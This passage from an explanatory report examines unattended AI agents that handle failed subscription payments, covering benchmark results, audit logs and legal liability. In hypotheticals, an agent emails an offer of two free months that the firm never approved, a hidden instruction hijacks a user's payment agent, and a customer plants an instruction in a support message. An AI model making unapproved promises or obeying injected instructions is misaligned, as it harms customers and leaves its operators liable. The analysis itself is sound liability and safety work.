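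The test has 1,120 scenarios. Software compares every change the agent makes with a list of the correct changes, so an agent that does the right thing but also sends an unwanted email fails. Agents can read data without penalty. The table shows results for five of the strongest configurations, including the scores most relevant to event-driven work. "Adaptability" covers tasks in which something changes, "time" covers tasks with deadlines, and "noise" adds random tool errors and irrelevant events.

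| Model | Overall | Adaptability | Time | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 42.1% | 40.4% | 0.0% | 35.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking | 37.8% | 42.1% | 8.5% | 31.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 34.8% | 38.1% | 8.1% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5 (low) | 34.6% | 30.2% | 2.3% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 17.5% | 7.3% | 20.4% |

With reasoning set to "high", GPT-5 scored zero on timed tasks, mostly because it reasoned for so long that it missed the deadlines. When the researchers stopped counting thinking time, its score on these tasks rose to 34.4%. With minimal reasoning and thinking time counted, it scored 5.2% on them, but its overall score fell to 18.2%.

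This weakness matters little for failed payments, since a reminder can wait a few minutes. The low scores for adaptability and noise are more worrying, because customers can pay while the agent is running and email services can fail. But the subscription firm's task is much narrower than Gaia2's, and the runtime can do most of the checking.

These scores are also old. In a June 2026 copy of Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard*, GPT-5 (high) was still first and the latest entry was from September 2025, so the leaderboard doesn't show how much agents have improved since then.

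Newer tests suggest that agents still struggle with changing conditions. *CLASHarness* (2026) tests agents that operate computers when several agents' work conflicts. GPT-6 Astra had the best pass rate, at 28.7% overall and 18.6% on the hardest tasks, and Claude Opus 5 passed about 25%. Astra's average score was much higher, at 66.8%, which suggests that agents often completed only part of a task. A partly completed task may be worse than one never started if the agent can suspend customers.

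*AdaExploreBench* (2026) tests whether agents notice that the hidden rules of their environment have changed, and finds that current agents still have limited ability to do so. The firm's agent would face a similar problem if Stripe changed the meaning of a decline code, or if the firm changed its refund policy without updating the agent's instructions. *STT-Arena* (2026) similarly tests agents with sudden changes that force them to abandon their original plans.

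None of these benchmarks covers failed subscription payments, so a subscription firm needs its own test. It could replay last month's 400 events against test accounts and introduce one fault at a time: a payment that arrives between the check and the email, a crash just after a charge, or an email service that accepts a message but never replies. For each fault, it should count the charges and emails in the test accounts rather than rely on the agent's report.

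## Who answers for what the agent did

When a fault gets past the firm's tests and harms a customer, someone has to find out who or what caused it. The name on the action is a poor guide because, according to Anthropic, whatever a Claude Code routine does through a connected account appears under the user's name. Code changes carry her GitHub name and Slack messages come from her account, even if she was asleep when the agent wrote them.

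### What a log must contain

The name on an action shows whose account the runtime used, but other people may have influenced what the agent did with it. Cursor allows a creator to let teammates edit an automation that runs under her account, so a pull request in her name could follow instructions that a colleague changed the day before. A customer's message or a false notice from another company could also have led to the pull request.

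Suppose Ana Ruiz pays on Sunday evening, Ben Carter approves the now outdated suspension on Monday morning, and the firm's runtime carries it out. The firm needs six kinds of record to reconstruct the run.

| Record | Contents in this case | What the firm can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The notice that started the run, its ID and its time of arrival | Whether a real event was behind the run |
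| Grant | The key or account that the runtime used, with its scope at the time | Whether the agent had permission |
| Instructions | The version of the agent's instructions, the version of the model, and all the text the agent read | Whether a bad instruction or a hostile message misled it |
| Proposed action | The exact call to suspend customer `cus_001` | What the model chose |
| Check | The invoice as the runtime fetched it on Sunday, the rules it applied, and Ben's approval | Who or what let the action through |
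| Result | The reply from the firm's access system, with the time | What changed, and when |

The fifth record shows that the fault was in the runtime, which relied on an invoice it had fetched almost a day earlier without checking it again. A different model would not have prevented the mistake, and Ben made a sensible decision on the facts he had.

The products' records may not be enough. On Cursor's Enterprise plan, the audit log shows when someone creates, edits, switches on or off, or deletes an automation shared with the team. It omits private automations, and it records changes to settings, not the reason a particular customer lost her account. Claude Code keeps past sessions when a user deletes a routine, but the user can delete the sessions too. A firm should therefore copy its logs to storage that neither the agent nor its creator can change. Because the logs contain customers'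 messages, the firm should also restrict who can read them, and should delete them once a claim is no longer possible.

### When an automated message binds the user

In the United States, the main rules are in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute that nearly every state has adopted. Under section 14, two computer programs can form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. A program can also form a contract with a person. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* is one state's version.

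The drafters regarded such a program as a tool of the person who uses it, and found the necessary intention in how that person programs and uses it. In one of their examples, which is close to an event-driven agent, a computer orders goods in its owner's name when it receives certain information about stock, and the order counts as the owner's. They assumed that programs would follow preset instructions, but they also foresaw software that could learn and devise its own instructions, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition.

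A US firm therefore can't escape a promise just because nobody read the email before it went out. But state contract law, not Section 14, determines whether there was an offer, whether the customer accepted it, and what the terms were.

The Act also treats mistakes by people differently from mistakes by software. If Ana Ruiz typed 11 months instead of 1 in an order to the firm's agent, and the agent gave her no chance to correct it, she could cancel the order. She would have to report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning what she received, and not have benefited from it. The firm can't remove this right in its terms. The firm has no such right when its own agent makes the error, and has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which is usually harder to do.

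A newer text deals directly with unpredictable software. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on international trade law, published its Model Law on Automated Contracting with a guide for legislators, after the General Assembly had recommended the law to all states in December 2024. It has no force in a country until that country enacts it. Its main rules are:

- The parties can agree on how to decide whose action an automated action is. Otherwise it belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose.
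- An action doesn't stop being the user's only because its outcome was unexpected.
- A party that breaks a law or a contract can't excuse itself only because it used an automated system.

To identify "the person who uses the system", the guide suggests looking at who deployed it, who controlled its settings and who benefited. For the failed-payment agent, all three point to the subscription firm. The guide separates the question of whether an email counts as the firm's from the question of liability, which other law decides.

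The Model Law also offers states an optional rule on unexpected actions. Under it, a customer can't rely on an automated action if the firm could not reasonably have expected it and the customer knew, or should have known, that the firm didn't expect it. An honest customer with no reason for suspicion can therefore keep what the agent gave her.

### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned wrong advice rather than a contract. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told him that he could travel first and apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. He bought two flights for about C$1,630, and the airline then refused the reduction because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

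The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a business to pay for losses a customer suffers by reasonably relying on its careless statement. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot. The chatbot's answer had included a link to the correct policy, but he saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

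This makes it risky for a firm to rely on a link to its terms at the bottom of an agent's email. But the case decides less than people sometimes claim:

- Small-claims decisions of this kind don't bind other courts, even in British Columbia.
- The tribunal didn't hold that the chatbot had made a contract.
- Air Canada's defence based on its own terms failed because it never supplied the relevant text. Another firm's terms might protect it.
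- The airline gave no information about how the chatbot worked, and the company that built it wasn't a party, so nobody decided whether the airline could recover the money from its supplier.
- The chatbot only gave information. It didn't charge a card or close an account.

### When software moves money

Payments have their own rules, mainly about whether the customer or the bank bears a loss. In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and she got no benefit from it. But if she gave someone her card or login, that person's transfers count as authorised, even those beyond what she allowed, until she tells the bank that the person no longer has permission.

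Suppose Ana Ruiz lets her own agent pay the firm $49 from her bank account, and it pays $490. On one reading, the agent is her tool, so she made the transfer herself. On another, she gave her login to the company that runs the agent, and that company exceeded its authority. Either way, she would probably have no claim for an unauthorised transfer and would have to ask the firm for the extra $441. Disconnecting the agent might not protect her later, because the rule depends on whether she has notified the bank.

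The answer is less clear if an attacker hijacks her agent with a hidden instruction. The official commentary on Regulation E counts a transfer as unauthorised if a thief obtained the card or login by fraud or robbery. Here the attacker never obtains the login but makes her agent use it. She could argue that the attacker initiated the transfer, while the bank could argue that her own software did.

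In the European Union, the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) treats a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form she agreed with her bank. If she denies consenting, a record that someone used her login is not necessarily enough to prove that she did. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. But she bears the whole loss if she was grossly negligent with her login, and a bank could argue that giving it to an agent was gross negligence. Neither PSD2 nor Regulation E mentions AI agents.

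A signed mandate with a $49 limit would be good evidence that she never agreed to $490. Few people will have one soon. *SoK*, a survey of security in agent payments (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), describes Google's AP2 as a proposal without a widely adopted reference implementation as of early 2026.

The firm's agent is in a different position because Ana Ruiz has already agreed to let the firm charge her card. If the agent charged $49 twice to a US debit card, she could report the second charge to her bank as an error, generally within 60 days of the bank sending the statement. In the EU, she could also ask for a refund within eight weeks if her authorisation didn't state the exact amount and the charge was higher than she could reasonably have expected. A bank that refunds a mistaken card payment usually recovers the money from the business, so the firm would end up paying, often with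 an added fee.

### Permission from the other service

A user can let an agent into her account, but the company that runs the website may still object. The leading US case is Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser. Comet's agent can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. In November 2025 Amazon demanded that Perplexity keep the agent out of its store, and accused Perplexity of disguising it as an ordinary Chrome browser.

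The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* reports that a federal judge in California barred Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon in March 2026, after finding strong evidence that it broke the federal law against computer hacking. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned the ban. It held that Perplexity's users, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes a passage saying that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

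MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September. The ruling is the first by a federal appeals court on agents that use websites for people, but it concerns only a temporary ban. The judges decided that Amazon was unlikely to win on its hacking claim, and the lawsuit continues.

The court's reasoning may not cover unattended runs. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, the court treated the user as the one gaining access because Comet needs her direction to use Amazon. If a webhook starts an agent while the user is asleep, nobody is directing it at that moment. A court could treat the trigger she set up months earlier as her direction, or it could decide that the company whose servers visited the website was the one that accessed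 it. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same court ruled against a company that had its users' consent but kept accessing Facebook after Facebook told it to stop.

The ruling also has a downside for users, who may have to answer for breaking Amazon's terms if they are the ones accessing the site.

The ruling also does not require Amazon to serve agents. In September 2026, Amazon reportedly blocked purchases by Meta's Muse. A shop can refuse an order or close an account without proving that anyone committed a crime, although competition law or other laws may limit this.

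The failed-payment agent avoids the problem when it uses a Stripe key, because Stripe issues keys for software to use. If the firm instead gave the agent a browser signed in to the support desk's website, the agent would have Ben's permission but perhaps not the support desk's. The firm should read each service's terms before an agent uses it this way.

### A paying customer loses access

When the runtime suspends Ana Ruiz on Monday although she paid on Sunday, she bears the first loss. If she gets access back on Friday, she has lost four days of a $49 subscription, worth about $6.50. Her loss could be much larger, for example if she needed files in the service for a job worth $500.

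Her claim is against the firm, which took her money and didn't supply the service. In a US contract claim, she generally doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, so it doesn't matter whether the model, the runtime or Ben made the mistake. In a country that had enacted UNCITRAL's Model Law, the firm couldn't use the automation as an excuse either. In the EU, Directive 2019/770 gives consumers the right to have a faulty digital service fixed and, in some cases, to pay a lower price. The $500 is harder to recover, because US courts usually award only losses that the firm could have foreseen when she subscribed, and the firm's terms may exclude them.

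The firm may then have a claim against someone else, unless its own programmers forgot the second check of the invoice. If it bought the runtime from a company that had promised such a check, it can claim for breach of that promise, but standard software contracts often limit compensation to the fees paid over some period. UNCITRAL leaves claims against suppliers entirely to other law.

In a negligence claim, a court asks whether the firm took reasonable care, but how much checking that requires is also unsettled. No accepted standard yet sets how old an unattended agent's information may be when the agent revokes someone's access. A firm that ignored Stripe's advice on when to revoke access would have a weak defence.

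### An unapproved discount

Suppose the agent writes to Ana Ruiz: "Update your card by Friday and your next two months are free." She updates it on Thursday, but the firm never approved the offer, and its billing system charges her the usual $49 in December. Honouring the offer would cost the firm $98, but if it refuses, she initially bears the loss.

Under US state law she has a good argument that she accepted an offer. The email set a condition, she met it, and subscription companies often make such offers, so she had no reason to doubt this one. Section 14 stops the firm from objecting that no employee saw the email. If the agent had written "your next two months are free" without asking for anything in return, her claim would be weaker, because US courts usually don't enforce a promise of a gift unless the other person relied on it.

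In British Columbia, the reasoning in *Moffatt* might help her, but it could give her less than a contract claim, which would give her the two free months whether or not she had planned to cancel. The Civil Resolution Tribunal put the passenger in the position he would have been in without the wrong advice. If she would have kept her subscription anyway, the false offer cost her nothing. If she had planned to cancel and stayed only for the free months, she could claim what she paid because of the offer.

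UNCITRAL's optional rule on unexpected actions would probably not release the firm from the offer. A firm that lets an agent write its own emails could reasonably expect an offer like this, and Ana Ruiz had no cause for suspicion. If the email had offered free service for life, she could not have relied on it, because she should have realised that something was wrong. A customer who planted an instruction in her support message to obtain the offer could not rely on it either, since she would know that the firm hadn't intended it.

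A single mistaken offer costs little, and the firm should usually honour it. If the agent made the same offer to all 400 customers whose payments failed that month, and all of them accepted, the firm would lose $39,200. It might want to recover the money from the agent's developer. That would be difficult if the developer had warned that the model could write false statements, and easier if a supplier had sold the firm a check that was meant to catch unapproved offers but never ran. How courts will divide such losses is still largely unknown.

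### The user, the developer or the operator

The case for holding the user responsible is that the user chose the task, granted the permissions and gets the benefit. The subscription firm decided that its agent could suspend people, and it could have removed that tool. Its customers also know the firm and can find it, but they may never learn whose model it uses. This approach is hard on small firms, which can't inspect a model and may miss a rare fault when they test it.

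A developer can fix a fault once for everybody, and may know about weaknesses that no single user would discover. Making developers pay for the harm these faults cause would give them a reason to fix them. But the developer of a general model doesn't know that a firm will let the model suspend customers after one failed payment, or that a user will tell it to "do whatever it takes". A developer who had to pay for the harm from every such decision would probably forbid many useful tasks or charge careful firms for the mistakes of careless ones.

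The operator of the runtime often has the most practical control because it holds the credentials, verifies the events, keeps the logs and can cap the number of actions. When n8n failed to check the signatures on Stripe's events, no user could have prevented that failure by writing better instructions. But an operator that carries out exactly what the user configured has little reason to accept liability for a bad configuration. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home is both operator and user.

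The fairest arrangement for a customer is to let her claim from the firm she dealt with, and let the firm recover from whoever controlled the part that failed. Otherwise Ana Ruiz would have to work out whether a model, a runtime or an instruction had locked her out, using records she can't see. At present, though, suppliers' contracts may limit what the firm can recover. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, cover software, but only for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data, so they wouldn't cover the lost access or the discount.

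Lawyers are still drafting rules to fill these gaps. The European Law Institute, an independent organisation that proposes legal reforms, adopted model rules in 2025 for digital assistants that make contracts for consumers. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) proposes standard terms for contracts between businesses, but the May 2026 version was a working draft that the institute had not approved.

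Until such rules exist, much depends on the contract between the firm and its suppliers. It should set out who pays if a promised check fails, require suppliers to give notice before changing the model, and give the firm a right to the complete log of every run. UNCITRAL's guide warns that information about how a system works may be unavailable when a third party runs it. Without that information, the firm could compensate Ana Ruiz and then be unable to prove who was at fault.
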